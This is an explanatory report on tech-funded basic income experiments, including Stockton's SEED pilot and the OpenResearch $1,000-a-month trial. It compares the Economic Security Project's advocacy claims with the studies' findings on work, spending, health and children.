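# The Economic Security Project and tech-funded basic income experiments: from shared worry about automation to rival answers to AI job loss

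## 2016 to 2021: two efforts begin with automation and take different paths

The Economic Security Project (ESP) is a US advocacy group, founded in 2016, that campaigns for regular cash payments to people on low incomes. That same year Sam Altman, then president of the startup investor Y Combinator and now head of the AI company OpenAI, began a research project on basic income that grew into a trial with 3,000 participants. Both efforts started from a worry that machines would take over much paid work, and some of the same people were involved in both. Within five years, ESP was presenting cash mainly as a remedy for poverty and inequality, while Altman still expected machines to take over much paid work and had moved towards giving every citizen a share in company and land wealth.

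In 2016, people often used "basic income" loosely for two different policies. A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to everyone, whatever their income, with no conditions. A guaranteed income is also a regular cash payment that people can spend as they like, but governments and charities usually limit it to people with low incomes. Suppose the payment is $500 a month, and one single adult earns $20,000 a year while another earns $200,000. Under a UBI, each receives $6,000 a year, though the richer one will probably pay more than that back in tax. Under a guaranteed income with an income limit of $50,000, only the first receives the $6,000.

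### Y Combinator asks for a researcher

Altman announced YC Research, a research arm of Y Combinator, in October 2015, and Y Combinator named OpenAI as its first affiliated group that December. The basic income project followed in January 2016, when Altman (2016), in *Basic Income*, advertised for one researcher to work full-time for five years on a study that would give a group of Americans enough money to live on. He gave no date but was "fairly confident" that some version of the policy would arrive at a national scale as technology continued to eliminate traditional jobs and create "massive new wealth".

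He wanted to know whether people with a basic income would sit around playing video games or create new things, and whether they would be happy and fulfilled. He also wanted to know whether they would accomplish far more without the fear of hunger and create more economic value than they received. He called a national programme's effect on the cost of living important but beyond the study's scope.

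These questions are about how people behave when they have extra cash. A trial can answer them, at least in part, but only for people living in an economy that still has jobs to offer. From the first announcement, Altman's motive was the prospect of a future economy with fewer jobs. Paying a few hundred or a few thousand people cannot create that economy, so the project could not test how people would behave in it.

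By May the project had chosen a research director, Elizabeth Rhodes, from more than 1,000 applicants. She had just completed a doctorate in social work and political science. *Moving Forward on Basic Income* (Altman, 2016), a post that Rhodes and her colleague Matt Krisiloff also signed, described a short pilot in Oakland, California. The pilot would settle how to pay people, collect data and draw a random sample before a larger study. Krisiloff told Fortune (2016) that it would include fewer than 100 people and last six to 12 months. According to Business Insider's *One of the biggest VCs in Silicon Valley thinks he's found a way*, the pilot gave a handful of recipients between $1,000 and $2,000, and the next stage was to include roughly 100 recipients in two states.

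The May post also addressed the objection about cost. Its three signatories conceded that basic income "seems fiscally challenging today", but argued that if technology replaces existing jobs, it should also generate an abundance of resources and make living much cheaper. Basic income would then become affordable just when people need it. This argument assumes that a government can capture those resources, and the three admitted that they did not yet know how to pay for a basic income. Altman returned to the question of how to fund it in 2021.

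Rhodes brought a second motive. Her June 2017 slides, *Basic Income Project* (Rhodes, 2017), listed labour market changes alongside rising deep poverty and a safety net that could not meet present needs, let alone future ones. Years later she told Onello, in *Can Unconditional Cash Transfers Help Reduce Poverty?*, that Altman had originally wanted ways to soften job losses from AI. Her own work, she said, was on the safety net, and she had written a paper on the negative income tax (a scheme that pays people whose income falls below a set level). So almost from the start, the project was concerned with both whether cash helps poor people and whether it answers automation.

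By March 2021 the project was called OpenResearch. Its money no longer came only from technology circles. *Research update* (Cotter, 2023) listed the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation among its funders, along with individual philanthropists, entrepreneurs and businesses.

### ESP starts with much the same people

ESP launched on December 8, 2016, a month after Donald Trump's election. The Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN) reported that ESP's three co-chairs were Natalie Foster, a specialist in the future of work; Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook; and Dorian Warren, a fellow at the Roosevelt Institute. They committed $10 million over two years. Quartz's *Would a universal basic income fix US economic inequality?* said the money came from "both individuals and foundations" but gave no breakdown.

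The first grants funded the Roosevelt Institute to model the economic effects of cash stipends and the Niskanen Center to study ways of paying them. They also funded a group in Alaska to defend the yearly dividend that the state pays its residents from its Permanent Fund, and supported the charity GiveDirectly's long-running basic income study in Kenya.

In the Economic Security Project's founding text, *Statement of Belief, Signed by 100+ Leaders* (2016), the signatories wrote, "Automation, globalization, and financialization are changing the nature of work", and said these shifts required a new way to guarantee economic opportunity. Automation was the first of the three causes they listed, but they put poverty and a stagnating middle class ahead of all three. They promised to research and experiment with "recurring, unconditional cash stipends" but did not commit to a UBI.

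Sam Altman, Krisiloff and Rhodes, the leading figures of the Y Combinator project, all signed ESP's creed. Other signatories included venture investors such as Albert Wenger of Union Square Ventures, union leaders, and Alicia Garza, a co-founder of Black Lives Matter. The two efforts later disagreed about which problem cash should solve. Their disagreement was not between advocates and the technology industry, because ESP itself came out of technology wealth. Hughes had made his fortune at Facebook, and ESP's founders included technology investors.

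Hughes was already shifting his focus away from automation at the launch. He told Quartz that the conversation used to be about machines ending the need for millions of people to work, but that the cause of the economic crisis now mattered less than the crisis itself. He said he did not want to wait for "some far-off future to arrive".

### Hughes's plan for working people

In his 2018 book *Fair Shot*, Hughes turned that impatience into a policy proposal. According to Business Insider, he wanted adults with a household income below $50,000 a year to receive $500 a month, provided they were "working in some way". He counted full-time college students as working, along with people who care full-time for young children or an impaired older adult. To fund the payments, he suggested a 50% top tax rate for people with incomes of $250,000 or more. In WBUR's *Facebook Co-Founder Chris Hughes Is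 Making The Case For A Guaranteed Basic Income* (2018), he explained the tax as a duty of people like himself to "pay our share".

A narrower scheme appeals partly because it costs less. In an extract in The Philadelphia Citizen, Hughes estimated its cost at $290 billion a year, less than half of US defence spending. Paying the same $500 a month to all of the roughly 250 million American adults would cost $1.5 trillion a year, about five times as much.

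Hughes called his plan a guaranteed income, and recipients could spend the money on anything. But the work requirement is a large departure from the founding statement, and an odd one for anyone worried about automation. A warehouse worker replaced by a robot would get nothing until they found another job, unless they were studying or caring for someone. The plan makes much better sense as an answer to low and unstable pay.

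ESP's main campaign made a similar shift. Fast Company's *Facebook cofounder Chris Hughes has a $2.5 trillion plan to lift up the working class* recounted in 2019 that the group had begun with a basic income for all citizens and then turned to the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a federal programme for low-wage workers that dates from the 1970s. The credit already paid out some $63 billion a year to 25 million workers and their families, about $2,500 each on average. Enlarging it meant amending a programme that Congress and the tax authorities already ran, a far smaller political step than creating a UBI. ESP also worked state by state, and cited successes in California and Maine in a text carried by the research database LittleSis. But like Hughes's plan, the EITC mainly helps workers whom automation pushes into worse-paid jobs, and does little for those left with no earnings.

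The Economic Security Project changed its account of the problem along with its remedy. Its website now traces inequality to racism, old economic thinking that excuses it and "a wealthy few" who keep it in place. The site's summary of the challenge does not mention automation. Gender became part of the case largely through unpaid care. Hughes had treated care as work that deserved payment, and care for children and ageing parents became a large theme in the pilot that ESP backed in Stockton, California.

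### Stockton: $500 a month for 125 people

Michael Tubbs, then Stockton's mayor, announced the Stockton Economic Empowerment Demonstration (SEED) at an ESP event in 2017. Philanthropy funded the whole $3 million budget, and Penn SP2, the University of Pennsylvania's social policy school, put ESP's share at $1 million. SEED's organisers described it in their discussion paper as a test of a simple solution "to poverty and inequality". They first planned 18 months of payments and later extended them to 24.

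*Preliminary Analysis* (West, Castro Baker and colleagues, 2021) reports that the evaluators picked 4,200 homes at random in neighbourhoods where the median household income was at or below the city's median of $46,033, and invited the residents to apply. There was no income limit for individual households. From February 2019, 125 residents received $500 a month. One hundred of them made up the core research sample, and the other 25 formed a "storytelling cohort" who talked about the pilot in public. A control group of 200 received no monthly payment.

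The most widely reported result was a rise in full-time employment. The share of recipients with full-time jobs rose from 28% to 40% in a year, while the control group's share rose from 32% to 37%, so the recipients' gain was 7 percentage points larger. Interviews suggested how the cash might have helped. One man left a job to take an internship he could not otherwise have afforded, and another took time off to finish a real estate licence. Some women reported having much less freedom to take such risks because relatives depended on their unpaid care.

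West and colleagues listed among their key findings that the cash "enabled recipients to find full-time employment". That claim was too strong, because a gap of seven percentage points is only seven people in a group of 100, and with groups of 100 and 200, chance can easily produce a gap of up to roughly 12 points. The first-year report gave only descriptive figures for employment. *Impact of Guaranteed Income on Health, Finances, and Agency* (West and Castro, 2023), the two lead evaluators' final analysis, tested a broader measure that counted part-time workers and stay-at-home carers as employed. On that measure, the first-year gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.18, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 18% of the time). By then, the evaluators had usable first-year answers on employment from only 46 recipients and 65 control group members.

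Other first-year results held up better. Recipients' incomes varied by an average of 19% from month to month, compared with 26% in the control group. Recipients also reported less psychological distress and were more likely to be able to cover a $400 emergency.

The pandemic disrupted jobs and childcare in the second year of payments. Government aid programmes also began to offer financial help, as Evidence for Action's *SEED Fact Sheet* (2023) noted, which weakened the contrast between recipients and the control group that the trial depended on. The gaps between the groups in income swings, distress and emergency savings shrank until they were no longer statistically significant, though recipients still reported better physical functioning. West and Castro suggested that the gaps might have shrunk because too many participants had dropped out, or because $500 was too little against a shock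 of that size. By the end, only about 55% of recipients and 35% of the control group were still answering the surveys.

West and Castro also called the lack of a significant difference in work "particularly important", given fears that free money makes people idle. But the sample was too small to confirm a gain of several percentage points, so it was also too small to rule out a loss of that size. The far larger OpenResearch study did later find a small fall in work. The City of Alameda's *Rise Up Alameda Guaranteed Income Study* (2026), on a newer Californian pilot, gives another reason for caution about the Stockton headline, because it found recipients less likely than the control group to work full time, with similar weekly hours overall.

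The Stockton experiment is decent evidence that $500 a month steadied the finances and improved the mental health of people in poorer neighbourhoods during an ordinary year. It resolves very little about employment, and it did not test anything related to automation.

### Altman's plan to tax companies and land

In March 2021, the month the first-year Stockton results came out, Altman (2021) published "Moore's Law for Everything", an essay entirely about automation. He argued that software that can think and learn will do more and more of the work people now do, that the price of many kinds of labour will fall towards zero, and that power will shift from workers to the owners of capital. The title extends Moore's law, the decades-long pattern in which chips doubled in power for the same price about every two years, to housing, food and education. Altman wanted to tax assets instead of income,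 because he thought income taxes would work badly in an economy where wages made up a shrinking share.

He proposed an American Equity Fund. Each year, companies above a certain size would give the fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their private land in cash. Every citizen over 18 would receive a yearly distribution of dollars and shares, making the plan effectively a UBI.

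Altman projected a payment of $13,500 a year per adult after a decade. He valued US companies at $50 trillion and private land at $30 trillion, and assumed that both would double in ten years, to a total of $160 trillion. He subtracted 15% because the tax itself would lower prices, leaving $136 trillion. A 2.5% tax on that raises $3.4 trillion, or about $13,600 for each of 250 million adults. Without the doubling, the payment would be half as large, though Altman expected AI to speed up growth and make goods much cheaper.

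This was his answer to the question he had left open in 2016 of how a government would get hold of the abundance. He recognized some of the difficulties, including that companies might return money to shareholders instead of investing it in growth. At GovAI's seminar *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), he summed up the policy as "Make everybody an owner". He would later put more emphasis on ownership and less on cash. He also told the audience to take his technological predictions seriously, but said his economic and policy predictions were "probably bad".

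William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution, liked the spirit of the proposal but worried about administering it. If a government taxes companies and land, he pointed out, people will move their money into bank accounts, gold, art and yachts. For a gradual loss of work, he suggested some combination of a UBI and much larger wage subsidies modelled on the EITC, the credit ESP was campaigning to expand. He had no suggestion for the extreme case, in which income from labour falls to zero: "I don't know. That's just a totally different world".

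## 2020 to 2025: what the OpenResearch study did and found

The basic income trial Altman had proposed in 2016 was in its fifth month of payments when he published his plan for a citizens' fund in March 2021. From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 people on low incomes in Illinois and Texas received $1,000 a month, and a control group of 2,000 received $50. Recipients did somewhat less paid work than the control group, spent more, and felt better for about a year. After three years, their jobs were no better, they had almost no extra savings, and their physical health had not measurably improved.

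### Recruiting 3,000 people and keeping them

Two non-profit groups ran the payments in 19 counties around Dallas and Chicago, from city centres to farmland (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, 2024). Participants had to be aged 21 to 40, with a 2019 household income of no more than three times the federal poverty line. Their household income averaged about $29,900, so $1,000 a month raised it by about 40%. Roughly two-thirds were women and 57% had children at home. Only 58% had a job at the start, partly because enrolment overlapped with the pandemic.

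The organisers left out people in subsidised housing or in households that relied on certain disability benefits, because the extra cash could have made them lose that support. Illinois passed a law to stop the payments from counting against food stamps and several other benefits. Texas protected only Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and help with energy bills.

Most participants answered a letter that offered "$50 or more" a month. Everyone started on $50. After all 3,000 had joined, the researchers drew lots for the $1,000 payments, giving each person a one in three chance. People who lose interest in a study tend to do so in the first few months, so waiting let the researchers see who had stopped responding and balance the two groups accordingly.

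Similarly, the control group kept its $50 because the researchers wanted to give people who had missed out on $1,000 a reason to stay engaged (The 19th, 2024). About 97% of participants answered the main survey after 18 months of payments and 96% after 30 months, far higher response rates than Stockton's. Because of the $50, the trial measured the effect of an extra $950 a month, not $1,000.

Interviewers from the University of Michigan carried out the main surveys. Participants also filled in monthly online questionnaires and kept time diaries in a phone app. To measure employment, the researchers also used the wage records that employers file with states every quarter. These records don't depend on anyone's memory, but they miss the self-employed and many contract workers. 87.5% of participants agreed to let the researchers look up their records, and the researchers found records for a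 little over 70% of those who agreed.

The main results give the 30-month survey 70% of the weight and the 18-month survey 30%, so they mostly describe 2022 and 2023, after the worst of the pandemic. Pathways to Work, a US government review of evidence on employment programmes, rates the study's quality High.

### Who paid

Press reports put the study's funding at $14 million, $24 million or $60 million, and all three figures can be right. According to The Hustle's *What happened in Sam Altman's basic income study*, Altman gave $14 million and raised another $46 million, for a total of $60 million. The 19th reported that Altman and OpenAI together gave more than $24 million. If both reports are accurate, OpenAI's share was roughly $10 million.

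Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, gave more than Altman. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO's basic income recipients spend more on food, rent, and helping* lists $15 million from Dorsey and $6.5 million from Sid Sijbrandij, a co-founder of the software company GitLab, and reports that the project distributed $45 million. The three years of monthly payments come to $39.6 million, and the $50 payments during enrolment and the fees for completing surveys probably account for much of the rest. OpenResearch is now independent of Y Combinator, and The 19th described it as running independently of Altman and OpenAI too.

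### Less work, and no better jobs

In the January 2026 revision of their paper, Vivalt and colleagues estimate that the cash lowered the share of recipients who were employed by 4.1 percentage points. Recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the control group, and their individual income, excluding the transfer, was about $1,800 a year lower. Both differences amount to 5% or 6%.

These are differences between two groups that were both working more as the pandemic receded. According to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, the share of recipients with jobs rose from 58% to 72% over the programme, while the control group's share rose from 59% to 74%. Most of the lost hours came from recipients who left their main job, rather than those who dropped a second one or worked shorter weeks, perhaps because many low-wage jobs offer little choice over hours.

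OpenResearch's website still carries the smaller estimates from July 2024, when the results first came out. The paper has changed twice since then:

| The cash reduced... | July 2024 | September 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people in work | 2.0 points | 3.9 points | 4.1 points |
| Hours worked per week | 1.3 to 1.4 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| Individual income per year, without the transfer | $1,500 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
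| Other household income, per dollar received | at least 21 cents | 29 cents | 28 cents |

The first figure probably doubled because of the state earnings records. In the surveys alone, the cash lowers the share of people in work by 2.3 percentage points, close to the 2.0 points that Vivalt and colleagues reported in July 2024. In the state records alone, the fall is 6.6 points. The researchers now prefer a combined measure, which uses the records for people they could match and survey answers for those who did not agree to a match.

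The combined measure could count a recipient who swapped a warehouse job for freelance work as jobless, because freelance work may not appear in the state records. But the surveys showed no sign that the cash pushed people into freelance or gig work, so this probably doesn't explain much of the gap. The margin of error is also wide, from just under 1 point to a little over 7. The older figure of 2 points falls inside that range, though it is no longer the best estimate.

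The fall in work grew during the programme, then seemed to shrink near the end, when recipients searched harder for jobs. After the payments stopped, recipients still lagged behind the control group in state records, but by less than before, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Recipients used the time mainly for leisure. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise, job search or self-improvement. These are averages, and the recipients OpenResearch describes from its interviews made very different choices. Nathan cut his 50-hour week in half to spend time with his four-year-old son. Shawn, who had been working 72 hours a week, took a break and mostly played a game. Lisa took a lower-paid job in a new field, covered the shortfall with the cash, and two years later was earning close to six figures.

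Stories like Lisa's matter because one of the main arguments for unconditional cash is that it lets people hold out for better work, but such stories were too rare to show up in the averages. Across 35 measures of job quality, from pay and training to cancelled shifts, Vivalt and colleagues detected no overall improvement, and they could rule out an average pay rise of more than 58 cents an hour. Recipients stayed out of work longer, for an average of about 8.6 months at a time, compared with 7.8 in the control group. They were more likely to apply for a job but sent fewer applications.

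OpenResearch takes this to mean that the money let recipients be choosier about jobs. The paper more cautiously suggests that they may just have searched less hard, and the jobs they applied for were much like those the control group applied for. The paper's explanation fits the evidence better, because choosier applicants should have ended up in better jobs at least some of the time.

The effect on work may have differed by age and family status. In OpenResearch's 2024 analysis, recipients under 30 were about 4 percentage points less likely than their counterparts to have a job, while the estimated effect for those over 30 was zero. Single parents cut their work by 2.8 hours a week, more than other recipients did. These patterns are only suggestive, because testing many subgroups will produce some differences by chance, and these were not statistically significant after the standard correction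 for that problem.

Some of the younger recipients may have been studying. OpenResearch's *Education & Job Training* reports that recipients of all ages were 3.3 percentage points more likely than the control group to have pursued education or training in the final year. But the cash had no significant effect on how many people earned degrees. It also made recipients more interested in starting a business, but didn't clearly increase the number who did.

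Vivalt and colleagues asked researchers affiliated with the National Bureau of Economic Research to predict the study's results. The researchers predicted the fall in work fairly accurately but were too optimistic about wages and education.

### What a household gained

Recipients got $950 a month more than the control group, or $11,400 a year. For each of those dollars, their household's income from other sources fell by about 28 cents, or roughly $3,200 a year, leaving the household about $8,200 better off. At the 29 cents that Vivalt and colleagues estimated in September 2025, the loss is $3,300 and the gain $8,100.

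OpenResearch gives a lower gain, about $6,100, mostly because it used a different method. It compared average household incomes in the third year with the payments included, which were $57,710 for recipients and $51,570 for the control group. Without the payments, recipients' households had $5,260 less than the control group's. Vivalt and colleagues combined two rounds of surveys and adjusted for differences between the groups at the start, which gave a smaller loss of about $4,300.

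The researchers then reduced their estimate of that loss to $3,200. Participants had reported their household's income as a single total, and the same kind of question about individual income had shown a larger fall than state records and a source-by-source tally did. So the researchers assumed that the household figure was too large by the same proportion. They acknowledge that this correction is rough. Without it, the gain would be about $7,100. On any of these figures, the household kept more than half of the extra money.

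*Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics* (Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that household income excluding the recipient's fell by about $1,700 a year, nearly as much as the recipient's own. Partners were less likely to get a promotion or move to a better job, while other household members were more likely to take up education or training. A trial that tracked only recipients would have missed about half of the fall in earnings.

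The reduction in work would add little to a government's cost for such payments, because people on these incomes pay low tax rates. Vivalt and colleagues estimate the lost tax revenue at about 4 cents for each dollar paid out. Their estimate excludes any changes in the wider economy that might occur if millions of people received the cash.

### More spending, but no lasting savings

*The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets* (Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that recipients' households spent at least $300 a month more than control households, with the largest increases in housing, food and cars. Recipients were also more likely to move to a new home.

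Vivalt and colleagues traced about 30 cents of each extra dollar to higher spending and 28 cents to lower earnings, but couldn't account for the other 44 cents (these add up to slightly more than a dollar because net worth fell by about 2 cents). Very little of the unexplained money seems to have gone into savings. Participants probably forgot or under-reported some of their spending, as people do in other surveys. After correcting for this, Bartik and colleagues estimate that 38 to 50 cents of each dollar went on everyday goods and services, and another 18 to 24 cents on longer-lasting goods.

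Recipients built up slightly more assets but also took on more debt, so the effect on their net worth was close to zero. Their credit scores rose, but they were no less likely to fall behind on debts or go bankrupt. Under the standard economic model, people who know that a payment will stop should save most of it to spread the benefit over their lives. Vivalt and colleagues estimated that, by this model, recipients should have saved about 90% and spent only around $95 a month more than the control group, but recipients treated the cash as money to live on.

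### Health: relief in the first year

Participants' health care had plenty of room for improvement. At the start, 29% had no health insurance and 27% had skipped care they needed because of the cost. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) combined surveys with blood tests and other records to see what the cash changed.

In the first year, recipients reported much less stress and psychological distress than the control group, but the difference had gone by the second year. Recipients were also much better able to afford enough food in the first year, but no better able than the control group by the end of the programme. Vivalt and colleagues saw the same pattern in general well-being. Every measure improved in the first year, the gains were smaller and no longer significant in the second, and the estimates were slightly, though not significantly, negative by the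 end. Recipients also rated their own financial health higher early on, but this improvement faded.

The first year of payments, from November 2020 to October 2021, was also the most disrupted by the pandemic, so extra cash may have mattered more then. The Stockton results weaken that explanation, because the gains in mental health there came before the pandemic and faded during it. Vivalt and colleagues cite research on how people get used to better circumstances. A one-year trial would have made the effects of $1,000 a month look much better than the full study did.

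The cash led recipients to spend about $20 more a month on health care and to use hospitals, emergency departments and dentists more. But Miller and colleagues found no improvement in physical health, and on their overall index they could rule out a gain of more than 0.02 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary, and researchers usually call even a tenth of one a small effect.) The blood tests also showed no improvement.

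These results are convincing over three years for a group with an average age of 30. They are much weaker evidence about older people or illnesses that take decades to develop. The trial was too small to show whether the payments affected deaths, since the results are compatible with no effect or with a fall of up to 79%.

### Children and political attitudes

More than 4,000 children lived in the participating households. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) found that recipients spent 12.6% more than the control group on their children, on things such as clothes and baby items. Their parenting scores improved by 0.05 standard deviations, a small gain that came mostly from closer supervision. Families who started below the poverty line improved the most.

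The children did not clearly benefit. Recipients reported more stress and behavioural problems in their children, especially those aged 5 to 17. Krause and colleagues suggest that parents who watch their children more closely may notice problems they would have missed before. This is plausible but hard to check with data from the same parents. School records, which don't rely on parents' reports, showed no consistent effect on attendance, discipline or repeated grades. The cash also did not lead people to have more children, and the researchers could rule out an increase of more than about 15%.

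The payments had no effect on recipients' political preferences or participation, according to Vivalt and colleagues' summary of a companion paper led by David Broockman of the University of California, Berkeley. OpenResearch reports that recipients came to see work as slightly more important, both for individuals and for society, and as a condition for getting help from government programmes.

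## 2024 to 2025: how advocates, researchers and sceptics read the results

OpenResearch published its first results on July 22, 2024, and the Economic Security Project (ESP) responded the same day. In *New OpenResearch Results Further Prove Guaranteed Income's Critical Role in Supporting Families* (2024), Shafeka Hashash, an associate director at ESP, said the study "proves what dozens of pilots have already demonstrated: guaranteed income works".

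The press release listed five lessons. The first four were that cash let people pursue training and more promising careers, encouraged them to start businesses (especially Black participants and women), gave them time for their families and helped them choose where to live. The fifth was that guaranteed income is "not a silver bullet" and has to come with help on housing, childcare and health care. The claim about choosing where to live fits the papers, which found that recipients moved more often. The claims about business, education and family time fit the papers much less well.

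### Businesses, education and family time

ESP reported that by the third year Black recipients were about 9% more likely than the control group to have started or helped to start a business, and that "5% of women recipients" had done so. It misstated both figures, which made its own case look weaker. OpenResearch's *How Unconditional Cash Transfers Filled The Gap* reports a gain of 9 percentage points for Black recipients, a 26% increase. For women it reports a gain of 5 points, or 15%, which means that more than a third of women recipients had started or helped to start a business.

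Across all recipients, though, Vivalt and colleagues found an effect close to zero, and their margin of error rules out a rise of more than 2.6 points. The estimate grew over time and fell just short of statistical significance in the third year. The businesses were small. Some recipients printed T-shirts, and others bought a vending machine for their apartment block.

Cash could have helped women start businesses without changing the overall average, but only if it had made men less likely to start them. About two-thirds of participants were women, so a 5-point gain among them would add more than 3 points to the overall figure. To cancel that out, the share of men starting businesses would have to fall by about 10 points, and there is no obvious reason why extra money would do that. The third-year average was somewhat above zero, so the fall among men could have been smaller, and chance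 may also have inflated the women's result. The researchers had planned to split the business results by age and education, but not by race or sex, and OpenResearch itself labels the result for Black recipients exploratory. Such results are a weak basis for a national policy, but they are a good reason to run a trial designed to test them.

ESP cited a 3.3-point rise in the share of recipients pursuing education or training, and a rise of about 7 points among the poorest, though it again described both as percentages rather than percentage points. The measure covers any kind of course. Enrolment in formal post-secondary programmes rose by only 0.2 points in the final year, while the economists who forecast the results had expected a rise of 2.5 to 4.4 points. Recipients in their twenties seemed to complete slightly more post-secondary education, but older recipients completed slightly less,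 which fits the lack of any clear effect on degrees. More people apparently took up some training, but there is little sign so far of the long-term payoff that ESP said might follow.

ESP's account of the lost working hours is the hardest to defend. ESP said in the press release that recipients' shorter hours "can be largely attributed" to time with family, errands and medical needs, and described the cash as pay for unpaid work such as childcare. The time diaries, which participants filled in by 15-minute blocks on two random days a month, point to leisure instead, and parents who received the cash recorded no more childcare than parents in the control group. Recipients without children at home also cut their paid work more than those with children, the opposite of what one would expect if ESP's explanation were right.

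Single parents are a partial exception, since they cut their working hours more than other recipients. Rhodes told Onello that families spent more time together. Rhodes also said that diaries are difficult for parents doing several things at once, which is a fair criticism of the childcare figures. But the app also asked participants who they were with, and Vivalt and colleagues, including Rhodes, found no significant change in time spent with children or anyone else.

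The interviews help explain why the family story is so persuasive. According to The 19th, one mother told the researchers that the money let her leave her job to homeschool a child newly diagnosed with autism. Survey averages would not have revealed that detail. But interviews with about 155 people cannot show how common such choices were, or what the same people would have done without the money. Only the comparison between randomly chosen groups can show that, so general claims about the effects of cash should rest mainly on it. The interviews are better used to understand the effects that the comparison finds.

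### What the researchers concluded

Rhodes called cash "an imprecise instrument" in her interview with The 19th, because it changes different things for different people. Asking whether cash is good, she said, is like asking whether food is good. Ludden (2024), in *As new tech threatens jobs, Silicon Valley promotes no-strings cash aid*, reported some of the needs Rhodes encountered at enrolment. One person had finished beauty school but couldn't afford the licence, and another had wrecked a car and couldn't replace it. If the first buys a licence and the second a car, both are better off, but the average effect on licensing or car ownership will be small.

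This argument works for specific outcomes such as training or transport, but less well for general ones such as life satisfaction, because someone who gains from a licence and someone who gains from a car should both report that life has improved. On a scale from 0 to 10, the control group rated their life satisfaction at 6.9 on average, and recipients' ratings were 0.04 points lower, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

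Vivalt and colleagues concluded that the fall in work "does not appear offset by other productive activities". They also wrote that their results support both sides of the debate, and that policymakers should remember how highly recipients valued time away from work. "There's no judgment of people spending more time on leisure," Vivalt told the University of Toronto's economics newsletter. On this view, leisure benefits the people who choose it, even if it produces nothing others can tax or buy. ESP could have defended the extra leisure on those grounds instead of describing it as care work.

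OpenResearch also said its research was "not connected in any way to AI or its effects on work", according to SUCCESS Magazine. This accurately describes what the trial measured, but not why Altman proposed it.

### A call to stop studying and start paying

Some advocates thought the press had treated recipients unfairly. In a Fortune commentary that September, *How a Sam Altman-backed study into guaranteed income was widely misinterpreted*, Gerena (2024) blamed "painful stereotypes" for the conclusion that cash makes people less productive. Jesús Gerena runs UpTogether, a non-profit that manages guaranteed income programmes and had distributed more than $210 million since 2020.

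He listed the shorter hours, the lower earnings and the lack of any measurable effect on health without disputing them, and argued that they are disappointing only to someone who thinks poor people should work several exploitative jobs and go without leisure. People who believe in dignity and autonomy, he wrote, should see proof that guaranteed income is "a powerful tool". His disagreement was therefore mostly about values, and it is reasonable. But if more work and less work both count as success, no trial could show that a programme had failed.

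Gerena also rejected OpenResearch's call for more studies and wanted immediate investment in cash and public services. He said the study gave strong evidence for spending more on housing, health care and childcare. The study tested none of these, so a government would still need more research to choose between giving people $1,000 a month in cash and spending the same sum on rent support or childcare.

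### Baby's First Years

A second large trial, Baby's First Years, also had disappointing results, which Noble, Magnuson and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Effect of a Monthly Unconditional Cash Transfer on Children’s Development*. The trial recruited 1,000 mothers with incomes below the poverty line from maternity wards in four US metropolitan areas. It randomly assigned 400 of them to receive $333 a month and the other 600 to receive $20 a month. By the time the children were four, each mother in the higher-paid group had received about $16,000.

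The researchers chose four main outcomes in advance. To test vocabulary, children pointed to pictures that matched spoken words. To test executive function (the ability to follow and switch between rules), they sorted pictures by shape and colour. Mothers answered questions about emotional and behavioural problems, and electrodes on the scalp recorded brain activity. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of the four outcomes. The trial could reliably detect differences of about 0.2 standard deviations, so it might have missed a smaller benefit. Troller-Renfree, Costanzo and colleagues (2026) later reported higher activity in one band of brain waves among children in the $333 group, but the result was exploratory and they said it needed replication.

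The Economic Security Project's *The Case for Cash Remains Strong* (2025) blamed the results on the size of the payments, the pandemic and the inflation that followed. CLASP (2025), an anti-poverty group, added that the payments did not rise with prices or family size. These explanations have some merit, since inflation cut the payments' purchasing power by about 18% over the study period, and the payments raised mothers' net income by an average of only 14% over the first three years.

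Noble and colleagues considered the same explanations but also cited evidence against them from earlier studies, which had linked EITC and welfare-reform payments of a similar size to better school results. In the same statement, ESP cited research on the EITC and the child tax credit as evidence that cash can change the course of a family's life. The expanded child tax credit of 2021 paid at most $3,600 a year per child, or $300 a month, less than the $333 a month that ESP considered too little. The comparison isn't exact, because the child tax credit paid larger families more and the EITC goes only to people with earnings. But ESP still needed to explain why similar sums had worked elsewhere.

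Larger payments had not clearly helped children either. The OpenResearch study paid three times as much, and Krause and colleagues found little benefit to children in a paper dated eight days before ESP's statement. But they relied on parents' reports and school records, so their results don't show how $1,000 a month would affect a toddler's vocabulary.

Government aid during the pandemic could have masked the effect of the experiment's payments. In 2021 the mothers were eligible for about $15,000 in tax credits and relief payments, roughly double the previous year's amount. But mothers in the $333 group spent more time and money on their children than the other mothers did, and this difference held fairly steady before, during and after the pandemic. If government aid had masked the payments' effect, this difference should have shrunk. ESP also said the money "kept participants afloat",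 yet the two groups reported similar levels of material hardship.

ESP's explanations are reasonable hypotheses, but its statement reads more like an excuse because it left out the evidence against them. ESP also changed its standard of proof. In July 2024 it said a study it liked "proves" that guaranteed income works, but in July 2025 it described a trial it didn't like as one of more than 160 pilots. The trial's payments were due to continue until the children were just over six, and results from that age will better test whether the benefits take longer to appear. As of June 2026, Baby's First Years' *Publications, by date of publication* listed no results from that age.

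The other pilots don't settle the matter in the Economic Security Project's favour either. Its September 2026 memo, *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients*, reviewed more than 40 of them and concluded that cash "strengthens—not undermines—employment". A main finding was that full-time work increased among participants in many programmes. That alone doesn't show that the cash had an effect, because employment can rise just as much without it. Among OpenResearch's recipients it rose by 14 percentage points, but in the control group it rose by 15. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute working paper covering 30 randomized pilots, estimates that cash raised the share of people employed by an average of 0.8 percentage points. That is reassuring for anyone who fears mass idleness, but it is weak evidence that cash strengthens employment.

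### Piper and Bruenig on what cash is for

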